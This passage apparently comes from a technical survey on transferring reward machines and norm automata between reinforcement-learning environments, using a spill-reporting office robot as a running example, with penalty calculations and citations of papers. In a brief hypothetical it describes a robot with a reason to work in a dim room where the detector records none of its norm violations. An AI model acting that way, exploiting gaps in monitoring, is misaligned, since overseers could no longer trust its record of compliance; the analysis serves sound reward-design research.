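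A first-order machine is easier to reuse than an ordinary one. An ordinary machine needs a state for every set of checkpoints the agent may have visited, so two checkpoints require 4 states, four require 16 and six require 64. A first-order machine uses one state for all of these sets, and the policy for that state takes the record of visited checkpoints as input.

In the transfer experiment, the agent had to visit all yellow checkpoints in a grid and then go to a goal. Ardon and colleagues learned the automaton and its two policies with two yellow checkpoints, then reused them with four and with six. They retrained the policy for visiting checkpoints from its old parameters and left the policy for reaching the goal unchanged. In both cases the agent learned much faster than one trained from scratch. The agent trained from scratch also had to learn the automaton, so part of the advantage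 comes from reusing the automaton rather than the policies.

When Ardon and colleagues retrained both policies from their old parameters, learning was still noticeably faster with four checkpoints but only marginally faster with six. Much of the gain with six checkpoints therefore seems to depend on keeping a policy that still fits without retraining it. A single policy trained for the whole automaton failed when transferred to the new environment, even though the automaton was correct.

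Some norms keep the same form when the number of objects they cover changes. Suppose a robot must check every fire door before it locks up at night. One first-order machine would cover a building with two fire doors and one with six, and the robot would only have to relearn how to get from door to door. But "every" ranges over a fixed list of objects. This works for doors, but spills appear during the day, and each would need a name as it occurred.

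The reward is divided equally among all the policies that helped the agent reach its current automaton state, which could cause problems when the reward is a penalty. If the robot leaves a spill unreported, the policy for q0 receives half the penalty for what the policy for q1 did. The q0 policy might learn to avoid rooms where spills are common, which would reduce violations without teaching the robot to report spills.

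### A teacher's values on the arrows

The values from automated shaping rest on the assumption that every arrow takes one step. Singireddy, Nwaorgu and colleagues (2023), in *Automaton Distillation*, replace them with values that an agent has learned in practice. A "teacher" first learns the task in the source with a DQN and keeps a record of its steps. Each arrow of the automaton then gets the average of the teacher's Q-values over all the recorded steps that followed it:

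Q̄(u, ℓ) = average of Q_teacher over steps taken in state u with events ℓ

A "student" in the target uses these averages while its own estimates are still poor. Its update aims at a mixture of the teacher's average and the usual Q-learning target:

β Q̄(u, ℓ) + (1 − β) [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, u′, a′) ]

The weight β is 0.999ⁿ, where n is the number of times the student has trained on that arrow. It falls to one half after about 690 examples and to 1% after about 4,600. Singireddy and colleagues prove that the tabular version converges to the optimal Q-values if β goes to 0 and the usual conditions on learning rates and rewards hold.

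Only the automaton connects teacher and student, so their states and actions can differ. Singireddy and colleagues trained teachers on 7 by 7 grids and students on separately generated 10 by 10 grids, for three tasks whose automata had 4, 7 and 15 states. In learning curves averaged over 20 trials, the students learned faster than agents using CRM, Q-learning on the product or ordinary Q-learning. Students that moved through a continuous plane also learned much faster than agents that started from scratch.

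They also tried a static version, which computes the arrow values from the automaton alone, and explain when it can go wrong. In one of their tasks, the agent can finish by bringing home either a diamond or ten pieces of gold. The static version favours the diamond because that route has fewer arrows. But the agent first has to collect 30 pieces of iron to make a pickaxe, which takes a long time and does not show up in the automaton. The values from a teacher that has tried both routes include this delay.

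Loops in the automaton make such errors worse. In another task, the agent can carry only two pieces of wood at a time, so it alternates between collecting wood and making tools. The automaton places no limit on the number of rounds, although the real task does. Singireddy and colleagues argue that in such cases, agents that plan on the automaton alone can take longer to train than an agent without transfer. A norm automaton like the spill machine consists almost entirely of loops, because it returns to q0 after every report.

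Reusing learned values also has a limit. Singireddy and colleagues expect their method to work when the best policies in the source and target follow similar paths through the automaton.

### From values to preferences

*RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) uses the same averages to rank the agent's behaviour. In reinforcement learning from automaton feedback, the automaton scores whole trajectories instead of outputting rewards, and a neural network learns a reward function that gives higher totals to higher-scoring trajectories. The agent then trains on the learned reward. The static version learns the reward function once, while the dynamic version alternates between improving the policy and updating the reward function on new trajectories.

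The basic score is the number of subgoals completed in the right order, minus a small penalty for the distance to the next one. For transfer, the score also includes the sum of the teacher's averages Q̄ along the trajectory. Some students also mixed these averages into their Q-learning updates with a declining weight, as in automaton distillation.

The teachers learned four grid tasks on maps from 5 by 5 to 8 by 8. The students used the same automata on maps from 10 by 10 to 20 by 20, with extra obstacles or relocated subgoals. In all four tasks, students with a teacher's values earned more reward per training step than students without them.

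Alinejad and colleagues checked the scores on 200 trajectories from one task, in which the agent gathers equipment and defeats a dragon. The scores correlated with the reward earned (0.87) and the number of subgoals completed (0.92). The formula they cite for this test includes the number of subgoals, so part of the second correlation follows from how the score is defined. In a more informative test, they scored 200 unfinished trajectories using only the teacher's values, then let a trained policy continue 50 times from the end of each. The policy finished the task in 94% of attempts after high-scoring trajectories and 73% after low-scoring ones.

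They also report that their method learned faster than reward machines, but this result is hard to interpret because learning speed can depend heavily on reward values, and the paper gives two different sets for the competing machine. The main text lists a reward of 1 for each step of progress, while the appendix lists 5 for each subgoal, 10 for finishing and a penalty of 1 for subgoals out of order.

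Alinejad and colleagues argue that transfer scales well because its complexity depends on the compact automaton and not on the full state space. This is true of the amount of knowledge transferred. In Singireddy and colleagues' version of the dragon task, the automaton has 17 arrows, so the teacher passes on 17 numbers however large the map is. But the student must still learn Q-values for every combination of position, inventory and automaton state, and the number of combinations grows with the map. Although the 17 numbers may well help the student start in the right direction, they do not by themselves reduce the number of values it must learn.

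Their main theorem doesn't close this gap because it doesn't bound the number of steps needed for a given accuracy. It states that the agent's final policy is close to optimal for the true objective if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. They say a separate analysis of high-dimensional problems has yet to be tested empirically. The claim of faster learning therefore depends on the learning curves.

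The theorem also assumes that the learned returns are close to the true ones for most trajectories, and rankings alone cannot ensure this. Suppose one policy always earns 5, while another earns 0 or 9 with equal probability. The first has the higher average return, 5 against 4.5. If the learned reward function gives the squares of these returns, every trajectory keeps its rank, but the second policy now has the higher average, 40.5 against 25. Similarly, a ranking could establish that reporting a spill is better than leaving it, but not how much risk of a violation is acceptable for the sake of a delivery.

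### When transferred values mislead

A value attached to an arrow includes everything that usually followed that arrow in the source task. It becomes misleading if something else follows the same event in the target task.

Suppose the robot can fulfill its duty either by phoning the cleaner or by mopping up the spill, and the automaton has a separate transition for each. As before, leaving is worth 1 and γ is 0.9. In the old building, the cleaner answers immediately and the robot leaves one step after phoning, so phoning is worth 0.9. The robot leaves five steps after mopping, because it has to rinse the mop, so mopping is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

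In the new building there is a queue on the phone line, and the robot can leave only ten steps after phoning. Phoning is now worth about 0.35, so the robot should mop. With automaton distillation, and assuming that the student already has correct values for everything else, its estimate for phoning is

β × 0.9 + (1 − β) × 0.35

The estimate stays above 0.59 until β drops below about 0.44, so the robot prefers phoning for about its first 820 training examples of phoning, then switches to mopping. If the designer had fixed β at 0.5, the estimate would have settled at about 0.62 and the robot would have kept phoning permanently.

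An average can mislead even if no room has changed. Suppose half of the teacher's calls came from rooms where phoning was worth 0.9 and half from rooms where it was worth 0.35. The arrow's value is then 0.62, which is wrong for both kinds of room. If the new building has only rooms of the second kind, the student starts out phoning when it should mop.

Values that are too low are more dangerous for a norm, because the robot stops trying the action that would correct them. For example, in a building with no mop, a slow phone line and a penalty of only 0.5, leaving a spill unreported is worth 0.5 and phoning 0.35, so the robot learns to violate the norm. It then moves to a building with a fast line, where phoning is worth 0.9 and the same penalty should be enough, but the transferred value for phoning is still 0.35. The student's estimate rises above 0.5 only after about 320 training examples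 of phoning. If it phones only through random exploration, on one occasion in a hundred, and trains once on each call, it needs about 32,000 occasions, nearly all of them violations. Training several times on each recorded call would shorten this, as would starting with a smaller β.

Further learning corrects such errors in some methods and not in others:

| Method | Possible error in the target | Effect of further learning |
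|---|---|---|
| Automated shaping | Treats every arrow as one step | Tabular Q-learning still reaches an optimal policy |
| C-PREP | Advises a route that is short on the automaton but long in reality | The agent may learn to disregard the advice, but nothing guarantees it |
| FORM | Policy fits the old layout | Corrects the policies that are retrained, not the frozen ones |
| Automaton distillation | Averages reflect the source | Corrects the error if the student keeps training on every arrow |
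| RLAF | Averages reflect the source | Corrects their direct effect on the Q-values, but not their effect on the learned reward |

In RLAF (the last row), the teacher's values help decide which trajectories count as better, and their weight in that score does not decline. If those values overrate phoning, the learned reward can too, unless the other parts of the score outweigh them. More training then makes the robot better at earning the wrong reward. The dynamic version ranks new trajectories during training, but it uses the same teacher's values. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the rankings agree with the true objective.

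To reuse Ardon and colleagues' frozen policies, someone must know in advance which ones still fit. If the exit has moved, the policy for reaching it still sends the robot to the old location. Retraining everything would be safer, but with six checkpoints, doing so lost most of the gain.

### Extending these methods to norms

Singireddy and colleagues assume that the teacher and student have identical objectives, as do Alinejad and colleagues in their transfer experiments. But the usual purpose of transferring a norm is to keep it while the task changes. The value a mail robot learns for reporting a spill includes the rewards for mail it will deliver afterwards, which are irrelevant to a robot that empties bins. The norm's values would have to be separate from the task's, as in the per-norm Q-functions of Neufeld and colleagues. Even those depend on the policy under which the robot learned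 them.

A teacher that follows the norm also provides little information about violations, because the average for an arrow requires at least one recorded step along it. If the mail robot always reports its spills, its records contain no example of leaving with a report pending, so the arrow for that violation, which matters most, has no value. A teacher that often broke the norm would supply a better estimate. If the conditions for CRM hold, the designer can instead fill in the missing value using counterfactual experience from the teacher's ordinary exits.

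The automaton must also divide the robot's experience in a useful way. In the task automata, each arrow marks some progress, so the student can use its value to judge whether it is getting closer to the goal. In the spill machine, almost every step follows the same arrow, from q0 back to q0 with nothing to report, and the robot can't use a single average over all those steps to decide where to go. The transferred values could help it only while a report is pending or when a new duty arises, which may be a small part of its day. The average gain in reward or learning speed could therefore be close to zero even if the transfer prevented most of the violations.

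## Connecting the automaton to events in a new environment

The labelling function determines what an arrow's label, such as *spill*, refers to. Methods that attach values or policies to an automaton's arrows rely on that label meaning the same thing in both buildings. If the old building's camera detected any liquid on the floor and the new one detects only large puddles, the robot has a different norm, even though the automaton's graph is unchanged.

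### Moving an automaton step by step

The designer first has to decide what each event in the automaton corresponds to in the target environment. The spill norm has three events. *Report*, for example, may have been a button press in the old building and may be a radio message in the new one. *Leave* meant going through a door, so the designer has to define a new boundary for an open-plan office.

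A small change in how an event is defined can make the automaton penalize a robot that has complied with the norm. In the running example, *spill* is true only in the step when the liquid hits the floor. Suppose the new camera instead outputs *spill* at every step while the floor is wet. The robot reports, and the automaton returns to q0. On the next step the robot leaves, but the floor is still wet, so the automaton reads *spill* and *leave* together and subtracts the penalty. The robot can't leave without a penalty until the floor is dry, however often it reports.

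The second step is to supply a labelling function for the target environment. De Giacomo and colleagues use the same core software for the agent and its restraining bolt in every domain, but the sensors and formulas are specific to each. Even a robot that stays in one building may need two sets of sensors for the same bolt, virtual ones for learning in a simulator and physical ones for working in the real world. Krug and Neider point out that a labelling function has to be general enough for many tasks and specific enough for each one. Its designer must either keep extending it or try to cover every possible task from the start.

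The third step is to check the labels on short episodes whose correct outcome is known. The designer can stage these episodes, write down the events and automaton states that should follow, and compare them with the system's output. Some episodes must break the norm, to test the two transitions that carry the penalty. Comparing the states step by step also helps, because a missed violation and a false one cancel out in the total penalty.

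A few staged episodes can expose a wrong definition, but measuring a detector's error rate takes many more. If the detector misses 20 of 100 staged spills, its true miss rate is probably between 12% and 28%. If it misses none of the 100, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Staged spills may also be easier to detect than real ones if people put them in the middle of a well-lit floor.

### One set of norms in a store and a factory yard

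Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019), in *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, directly tested whether one set of norms can serve in two domains. They write norms about roles, actions and artifacts instead of particular robots and objects. Their norms for a store are that a buyer must get the goods, must pay at the place of payment, and must get the goods before paying. A "grounding" then specifies what each term refers to in a given domain:

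| Abstract term | Store | Factory yard |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | a robot called Robby | a robot called Forky |
| Get goods | pick up | lift |
| Goods | a battery | a box on a conveyor belt |
| Pay | transfer money | leave the box |
| Place of payment | the cash register | the hatch of a waste container |

At each point, the system checks the history so far and classifies each norm as fulfilled, violated or neutral. A norm automaton makes the same classification, though Tomic and colleagues define the three cases by logical conditions on histories.

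Tomic and colleagues also had to make the policy independent of the store. A network that takes each object as a separate input learns to pick up the battery, and would need retraining if the goods were a box instead. They gave the network details only of the objects named in the grounding, and for everything else indicated only that something was there. This reduced the input from 162 numbers to 39.

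Robby received a reward of 1 for fulfilling all the norms and lost 0.0001 per step. This was enough for it to learn with three items in the store. With 13 items, only one of ten training runs succeeded with the full input, while almost all did with the reduced input.

Tomic and colleagues then reused the policy from the larger store. When they replaced the battery with a drill, Robby found the drill, picked it up and took it to the register. The factory yard was harder because Forky moved at half Robby's speed in a larger space, and the boxes moved along the belt and were sometimes absent. Without further training, Forky lifted the right box and reached the hatch in most episodes, though Tomic and colleagues don't give an exact rate. Another 200,000 training steps didn't improve performance, and the reward began to fall. Agents that learned from scratch in the yard achieved nothing significant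 in 4 million steps.

This is good evidence that a policy can carry over when the designer changes only the grounding. It is weaker evidence about norms, because the norms were the whole task and Robby had no other goal that could conflict with them. Tomic and colleagues also measured reward without counting violations separately. The transfer did not include the rule that gives the paper its title, that a buyer must pay before leaving the store. They added that rule in a later experiment, in which they trained Robby in the store again.

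The extra norm made the reward for full compliance harder to reach, so they also gave Robby a partial reward for each norm it newly fulfilled, and none after a violation. With this help, agents with the full input improved steadily, but some runs had not reached good policies after 4 million steps. Agents with the reduced input did best. In the last experiment, a second robot acted as the seller and had to receive the payment at the moment Robby made it, which both robots learned to do.

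### Passing a restraining bolt to a different agent

The earlier Breakout experiment put a handwritten bolt on two agents that could perform different actions. De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues (2020), in *Imitation Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts*, consider a case in which nobody has written the formula down. An expert agent knows how to do a task but can't describe it. The transfer to a learner works as follows:

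1. The expert acts in the environment, and the bolt's sensors record the events. The expert classifies each history as good or bad.
2. A standard algorithm, L*, builds an automaton that accepts all the good histories and none of the bad ones.
3. The designer attaches this automaton to the learner as a new bolt, and the learner is rewarded for reaching an accepting state.

The expert and the learner can have different states and actions, and nobody has to specify how they correspond. In Breakout, the expert shot the bricks while the learner had to hit them with the ball. In Sapientino, an educational game about visiting coloured cells in order, the expert moved in four directions while the learner had to turn and drive. In a Minecraft-like grid, the expert jumped straight to any resource, while the learner had to walk. De Giacomo and colleagues report that the learner found an optimal policy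 in all three games.

The inferred automaton usually differed from the original, but the WhiteMech research group called it "close enough" on its page about the experiments, *Transfer Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts*. The group checked this by running the original automaton alongside the learner's final policy to see whether that automaton reached an accepting state. The same check would suit a norm automaton if there is a trusted version to compare it with.

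All three automata encoded tasks. The method also needs bad histories, which a game can produce without real consequences. For the spill norm, the expert would have to leave some spills unreported, or someone would have to make up the records.

The experiments changed the agent but kept the events. A broken column of bricks is the same event whether a shot or a ball broke it, and the bolt's sensors detected it in the same way. This made the transfer possible, and it suggests that, where they can, designers should define events by their results, as in "the cleaner has received a message". The experiments don't show what happens when the sensors change.

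### What one wrong label does

With an ordinary reward, a sensor error affects only one step. With an automaton, a single wrong label can leave it in the wrong state until another event brings it back. The spill automaton can go wrong in six ways:

| Error | Automaton's state | Correct state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed spill | q0 | q1 | No duty, and no penalty for leaving |
| False spill | q1 | q0 | A duty to report a dry floor |
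| Missed report | q1 | q0 | A penalty for leaving, although the robot complied |
| False report | q0 | q1 | The duty disappears |
| Missed departure | q1 | q0 | No penalty yet, and the duty follows the robot to the next room |
| False departure | q0 | q1 | A penalty for a violation that did not happen, and the real duty disappears |

After a missed spill, the automaton wrongly stays in q0 until the camera detects another spill or the robot leaves. When the robot leaves, q0 is correct again, but the robot has already broken the norm and the automaton has not recorded the violation.

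Suppose the detector in the new building misses 20% of spills at random and never raises a false alarm. Over a year, the robot makes 1,000 visits to rooms in which one spill occurs. It can't see the spills itself and relies on the automaton's state. The table compares three policies:

| Policy | Detected spills | Reports | Recorded violations | True violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports whenever a duty is pending | 800 | 800 | 0 | 200 |
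| Reports half the time when a duty is pending | 800 | 400 | 400 | 600 |
| Never reports | 800 | 0 | 800 | 1,000 |

The record is 200 violations short in every row, so it shows none for the robot that follows the automaton perfectly. Correcting it here means adding 20% of all spills, which requires an estimate of how many spills there were. Dividing the record by 0.8 to account for the miss rate gives the right answer of 1,000 for the robot that never reports, but 500 instead of 600 for the second robot and 0 instead of 200 for the first.

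Neither more training with the same detector nor a larger penalty helps, because the automaton never penalizes the robot in those 200 visits.

Training can make detection errors more harmful if they are not random. Suppose the detector works everywhere except in one dim room. Leaving that room is always worth 1, while leaving any other room after a spill is worth 0.9 because the robot has to report the spill first. If the robot can choose where to work, it has a reason to prefer the dim room, where nothing records its violations.

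With CRM, one wrong label can also produce several wrong training examples, just as an outdated step can.

### Duties that nobody has

Now suppose the detector also mistakes reflections for spills and raises a false alarm in 5% of the visits without a spill. The 1,000 spills occur over 50,000 visits, so there are 2,450 false alarms in addition to the 800 correct ones. A robot that always follows the automaton makes 3,250 reports, three quarters of them about dry floors, and the cleaner may stop responding. Each false alarm also reduces the value of leaving by 0.1 if there is an intercom by the door, or by about 0.65 if the robot must take the ten-step detour from the running example.

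The detector still records none of this robot's 200 true violations. For a robot that never reports, it records 3,250 violations when there are only 1,000. Depending on the robot's policy, the same detector can miss every violation or record more than three times the true number.

False alarms become a bigger problem when the event is rare. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, describe a detector by its sensitivity, the probability that it detects an event that has occurred, and its specificity, the probability that it stays silent when the event has not. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an alarm is correct:

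P(spill | alarm) = sensitivity × P(spill) / [ sensitivity × P(spill) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − P(spill)) ]

In their example, an agent moves around an office grid in which 2 of the 108 cells have a coffee machine. Its coffee detector has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.99. When the detector signals coffee, the probability that the agent has reached a machine is only about 65%.

This probability can change when a designer moves a detector to a new building, even if the detector works as before. Suppose the detector has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95. If 20% of visits in the old building involve a spill, 80% of alarms there are correct. If only 2% of visits in the new building do, about 25% of alarms are correct. Parac and colleagues estimate P(spill) and the probabilities of other events from how often each occurs in the environment, so a designer would need to estimate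 them again in the new building.

### Working with unreliable labels

One remedy is to track the probability of each automaton state instead of committing to one state. If b is the probability that a report is pending and p is the probability that a spill has just occurred, then b becomes b + (1 − b)p after a step without a report or a departure.

Suppose the robot multiplies the penalty of 2 by this probability. After an alarm in the new building, b is about 0.25. Leaving is then worth about 0.5 and reporting first is worth 0.9, so the robot reports. If there has been no alarm during the visit, the probability of an unreported spill is about 0.4%. Leaving is then worth about 0.99, so the robot leaves. The robot now has a reasonable estimate of its uncertainty, but it still commits the same 200 violations. It would report without an alarm only if the penalty were above about 23, and then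 it would report on every visit.

Tracking probabilities is more useful when there are several sources of evidence. If a second detector has the same error rates as the first, their errors are independent, and the robot responds to an alarm from either one, it misses only 4% of spills, or 40 of the 1,000. But the number of false alarms almost doubles, to about 4,780. If the detectors are cameras and neither can see clear water, the second doesn't help the robot find those spills.

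Small probabilities of a missed event accumulate over long episodes. In Parac and colleagues' example, the probability that the agent has reached a coffee machine is about 0.0002 in a step when the detector gives no signal. After 500 such steps, the formula above gives a probability of about 9% that the agent has coffee, even though the detector has never signalled a coffee machine.

Parac and colleagues go further and learn the reward machine itself from noisy labels. Their method, Prob-IRM, has four main steps:

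1. Calculate the probability of each event at each step.
2. Draw several plausible histories from these probabilities.
3. Search for a simple machine that explains most of the histories. It may leave some unexplained, at a cost that is lower for uncertain histories.
4. Train the agent with this machine, and learn a new one when the agent produces a history that the current machine probably gets wrong.

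They tested the method in discrete and continuous environments at several levels of noise. The machines encoded tasks, and agents with learned machines did about as well as agents with handwritten ones and better than agents that used a recurrent neural network to remember the past.

Norms could be harder to learn in this way. If the method is allowed to leave rare histories unexplained, it can discard real events as noise. To reduce this risk, Parac and colleagues add examples generated from the current machine, so that it keeps what it has already learned. But for a norm, the rare histories are often the violations, and the generated examples can't preserve a violation that the machine has never included. The method also assumes that the agent knows for certain when an episode ends and whether it has succeeded. An unreported spill doesn't end the robot's day, so the robot gets no reliable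 signal to learn from unless a supervisor notices the spill.

Krug and Neider remove the labelling function. The arrows of their symbolic reward machines carry conditions on the environment state itself, such as 2 ≤ x < 3 for a position x. The designer can supply either these conditions or only a template, such as x ≥ b₁ and x < b₂. Given a template, the algorithm finds values for b₁ and b₂ that fit the observed rewards. In their experiments, these methods did better than ordinary reinforcement learning and matched existing reward-machine methods that need labels.

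This saves work in the source environment but may make transfer harder. A range of coordinates that marks the kitchen in one building may mark a lift shaft in another. With an ordinary reward machine, the designer would replace the labelling function and keep the graph, but here the coordinates are part of the graph. A condition on a variable such as "depth of liquid on the floor" would transfer better if both robots measure it the same way.

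The way Krug and Neider's algorithm treats unfamiliar states is also risky for norms. If none of the inferred conditions applies, the machine stays in its current state and outputs 0, so under the spill norm, a spill unlike any in the source creates no duty.

A designer can also train a detector on labelled examples, as Li and colleagues do in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*. For transfer, the source of the examples matters, because a detector trained on coffee stains on pale tiles may miss water on a dark carpet. Labelled examples from the new building could correct this, but the old detector can't provide the labels, since the new one would learn to repeat its mistakes. People could check a sample of the visits without an alarm, but in the new building only about 4 in 1,000 of these would contain a missed spill. Staging 100 spills would produce about 20 misses with much less work than checking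 visits.

### When the event ought to mean something else

So far, the definition of a spill has stayed the same, and errors have come from the detector. But a detector that always applies the original definition correctly can still produce the wrong label if the new building has different rules about what counts as a spill.

Legal and moral philosophers call such rules constitutive norms. They have the form "A counts as B in context Y". *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* gives the example that taking an item from a shop and leaving without paying counts as stealing, unless the person is the shop's manager. A camera can show that someone left with an item without paying, but that is not enough to establish that they stole it.

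Suppose the robot moves from an office to a laundry, where the floor is wet all day and nobody minds. The detector finds every patch of water, and the robot reports each one. A better camera would only lead to more reports. The meaning of *report* can change too. In the old office, pressing the intercom button alerted the cleaner. In a new office, the button rings in an empty room because the cleaners use a phone app instead. The labelling function correctly detects each press and outputs *report*, so the automaton cancels the duty and records no violations, even though the spills are still on the floor.

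To find out whether the problem is the detector or the definition of a spill, designers can show recordings to whoever is responsible for the norm in the new building. If that person says the system missed a spill, the detector needs improvement. If they say there was water on the floor but it doesn't count as a spill there, the definition needs to change.

The definition is easier to change if the labelling function has two parts, one that detects physical facts such as water on the floor and one that defines what they count as. For the laundry, the designer could keep the camera and add a rule that water counts as a spill only in the corridor. The automaton would stay the same. However, the robot would also have to detect whether it is in the corridor, and it can get that wrong as well.

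The factory yard example from Tomic and colleagues shows how much such a rule can change, since their grounding counts leaving a box at a hatch as paying. A sensor can confirm that the box is at the hatch, but only a person can decide whether this should count as payment. Treating it as payment did no harm here, because the designers wanted the robot to fetch something and take it somewhere. If they had wanted a norm about payment, the robot would have met every condition without paying anyone.

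Tests on known histories catch this kind of mistake only if people who know the new building's rules set the correct labels. If the designer labels the laundry recordings using the old office's definitions, the detector could get a perfect score and still make the robot report every wet floor.

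## Resetting the penalties after a change

Even if the labels in a new building are correct, the robot may ignore the norm, because the designer chose the penalty for the old building. Raising the penalty can also fail, because the robot may stop doing its task.

### One automaton, three behaviours

For simplicity, this example leaves out discounting. In the old building, the robot gains 4 points by not reporting a spill, because it finishes its round sooner. The penalty is 5, so it would lose 1 point overall, and it therefore reports the spill. In the new building, the intercom is far away, so skipping a report gains 20 points. With the same automaton, labels and penalty, the robot now gains 15 points overall each time it breaks the norm.

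Suppose the designer raises the penalty to 25. Now the robot loses 5 points when it skips a report. But the new building has a busy doorway, and on 10% of trips someone spills a drink just as the robot goes through it. The automaton from the running example treats a spill and a departure in the same step as a violation, so the robot can't avoid these penalties once it sets out. If the robot reports every spill it can, it earns 2 points per trip before penalties. The expected penalty is 0.1 × 25 = 2.5 points per trip, so the robot loses half a point per trip on average, and it stays at its charging station.

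Suppose also that on another 30% of trips the robot comes across a spill that it could report. The average value of a trip is then:

| Penalty | Stay at the station | Go out and report | Go out and never report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| 19 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 21 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| 25 | 0 | −0.5 | −2.0 |

With a penalty below 20, the robot does best by never reporting, and with one above 20, by never going out. At exactly 20, all three policies are worth 0, so no penalty makes going out and reporting the single best choice.

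In general, let g be the gain from each avoidable violation, e the earnings per trip of a robot that reports when it can, and p the expected number of unavoidable violations per trip. The penalty w works only if

g < w < e / p

In the new building both limits are 20. If there were half as many doorway spills, the upper limit would be 40 and a penalty of 25 would work. The designer could also remove the upper limit by switching to the version of the violation formula that ignores doorway spills. The two versions gave the same behaviour in the old building, where nobody spilled anything in a doorway.

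### What the old penalty says about the norm

In the old building, a penalty of 4.5 or 500 would have led to the same behaviour as a penalty of 5, so the designer's choice of 5 is weak evidence of how serious an unreported spill is. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats every hand-designed reward this way, as an observation about what the designer wants, which can be interpreted only in the context the reward was designed for. Its approximate methods infer the true objective from the designed reward and the training environment, then plan cautiously in new environments. The robot's penalty of 5 would be compatible with any true weight above 4. A cautious robot that allowed for a weight of 100 would report its spills in the new building, but it would also have more reason not to go out.

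Someone who knows the new building could settle the question, though few building managers could say how many points to deduct for a violation. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) suggest an easier question as one of eight checks on a reward function. The designer calculates the level of risk at which the reward function would make the agent indifferent between two options, then compares it with the level people accept. They applied the checks to 19 publications on self-driving cars, and most of the reward functions failed the first three, including this one.

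The office robot is indifferent between going out and staying in when the penalty times the violations per trip equals its earnings per trip. With earnings of 2, the robot tolerates one violation every 2.5 trips if the penalty is 5, and one every 12.5 trips if the penalty is 25. A manager can judge whether either rate is acceptable. If a new task earns the robot 20 per trip and the norm stays the same, with its penalty of 25, the robot tolerates one violation every 1.25 trips.

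The acceptable rate may differ between buildings too. Knox and colleagues point out that whom a car affects, and how much weight their interests deserve, vary with the region where it drives. A hospital may want a higher penalty for unreported spills than a warehouse does, even if the lower penalty would be enough to make the robot report spills in both.

### Computing the smallest penalties that work

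In their first work on normative restraining bolts, Neufeld and colleagues found suitable penalties by trial and error. In their ordered version, the designer ranks the norms, and an algorithm calculates the smallest penalties that enforce the ranking. The ranking is lexicographic, which means it selects the policies with the fewest discounted violations of the top norm, then, among those, the ones with the fewest violations of the second norm, and so on, with the task reward considered last.

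The calculation has four steps:

1. Build the product MDP and treat each norm as a separate objective, with a reward of −1 per violation. The value of a policy is then a list of numbers, one for each norm and one for the task.
2. Run convex hull value iteration. Ordinary value iteration repeatedly updates one number per state. This version updates a set of lists per state and keeps those that give the highest weighted sum for at least one choice of penalties. The policies that remain form the convex hull.
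3. Pick the policy in the hull that comes first in the ranking.
4. Use a linear program to find the penalties r₁, …, rₙ with the smallest sum for which this policy beats every other policy in the hull by a small margin ε.

If V_T is a policy's task value, Vᵢ its value for norm i, and a star marks the chosen policy, the linear program requires every other policy to satisfy

V*_T + r₁V*₁ + … + rₙV*ₙ ≥ V_T + r₁V₁ + … + rₙVₙ + ε

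If the robot is at the door with an unreported spill, γ = 0.9, and leaving earns a reward of 1, the hull contains two policies. Reporting and then leaving has a norm value of 0 and a task value of 0.9. Leaving at once has a norm value of −1 and a task value of 1. Staying in the room is not in the hull because it is no more compliant than reporting and then leaving, and it earns less. The condition is 0.9 ≥ 1 − r + ε, so with ε = 0.01 the smallest penalty r that satisfies it is 0.11.

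Neufeld and colleagues prove that with the computed penalties, every optimal policy follows the ranking. But the guarantee holds only for the environment and task used in the calculation, and the smallest sufficient penalties leave almost no room for change. The computed penalty of 0.11 fails if someone removes the intercom, because the agent will take the ten-step detour only if the penalty is above about 0.65. A designer who expects changes could use a larger ε, within any upper limit that unavoidable violations impose.

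The second step takes the most computation. In the worst case, the hull contains as many policies as there are ways to assign an action to every state. With 4 actions and only 10 states, that is more than a million policies, and each norm automaton multiplies the number of states. For two norms in the Travelling Merchant grid, the computation took about 2.5 hours on one processor core and up to 256 GB of memory. Value iteration also requires the transition probabilities, so the designer needs a model of the new environment, even though Q-learning can then train the agent without one.

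If a norm is suspended, the designer only has to solve the linear program again. A new layout, a new task or an additional norm changes the values themselves, so the designer has to redo the whole calculation. If every task reward grows by the same factor, the designer can multiply all the penalties by that factor.

### The same ban at 57.5 and at 2.9

The merchant experiments show how far the penalty for one norm can vary. The automaton for the ban on dangerous areas is the same in each row:

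| Norms | Movement | Penalty for danger | Penalty for the other norm | Merchant's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on danger only | Free | not given | none | Circles near home until time runs out |
| Reach the market before sunset, then ban on danger | Free | 57.5 | 15.5 | Crosses one dangerous area, avoids the second |
| Ban on danger, and hand over goods if attacked | Forced towards the market | 2.9 | 67.7 | Crosses one area, hands over its goods, avoids the second |

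In the second row, the higher-ranked norm has the smaller penalty, because a penalty only has to offset what the agent would gain by violating the norm instead of complying. The merchant already has a reason to reach the market, where it sells its goods, so the sunset norm needs only a modest penalty. The ban's penalty has to outweigh the extra resources on the route through the second dangerous area. A designer who ranked the norms by penalty would get their order backwards.

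The penalty for danger is about 20 times as high in the second row as in the third. The other norm could explain part of this, because a merchant who must hand over its goods when attacked gains less from a dangerous route. The movement rule could also contribute, because Neufeld and colleagues forced the merchant towards the market to keep it from getting trapped around its home, which removed circling as an alternative. Both changed at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Computing the penalties for each pair of norms under both movement rules would separate the two effects.

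Neufeld and colleagues computed each set of penalties for its own setting and did not transfer any of them to another. If the designer kept the sunset penalty at 15.5 and reused the danger penalty of 2.9, their sum would be far below the minimum that the linear program found, so they could not enforce the ranking by the required margin. The reverse swap, with 57.5 in the third row, is probably harmless because a merchant that has to keep moving towards the market can't respond by circling.

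In the third row, the designer does not need to decide which norm ranks higher. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) compares decisions by adding up weighted violations, so violating both the first norm and its contrary-to-duty obligation is worse than violating the first alone, whatever the two positive weights are. However, that comparison ignores the task. The merchant's goods are worth money at the market, so the penalty for keeping them has to be large, here 67.7.

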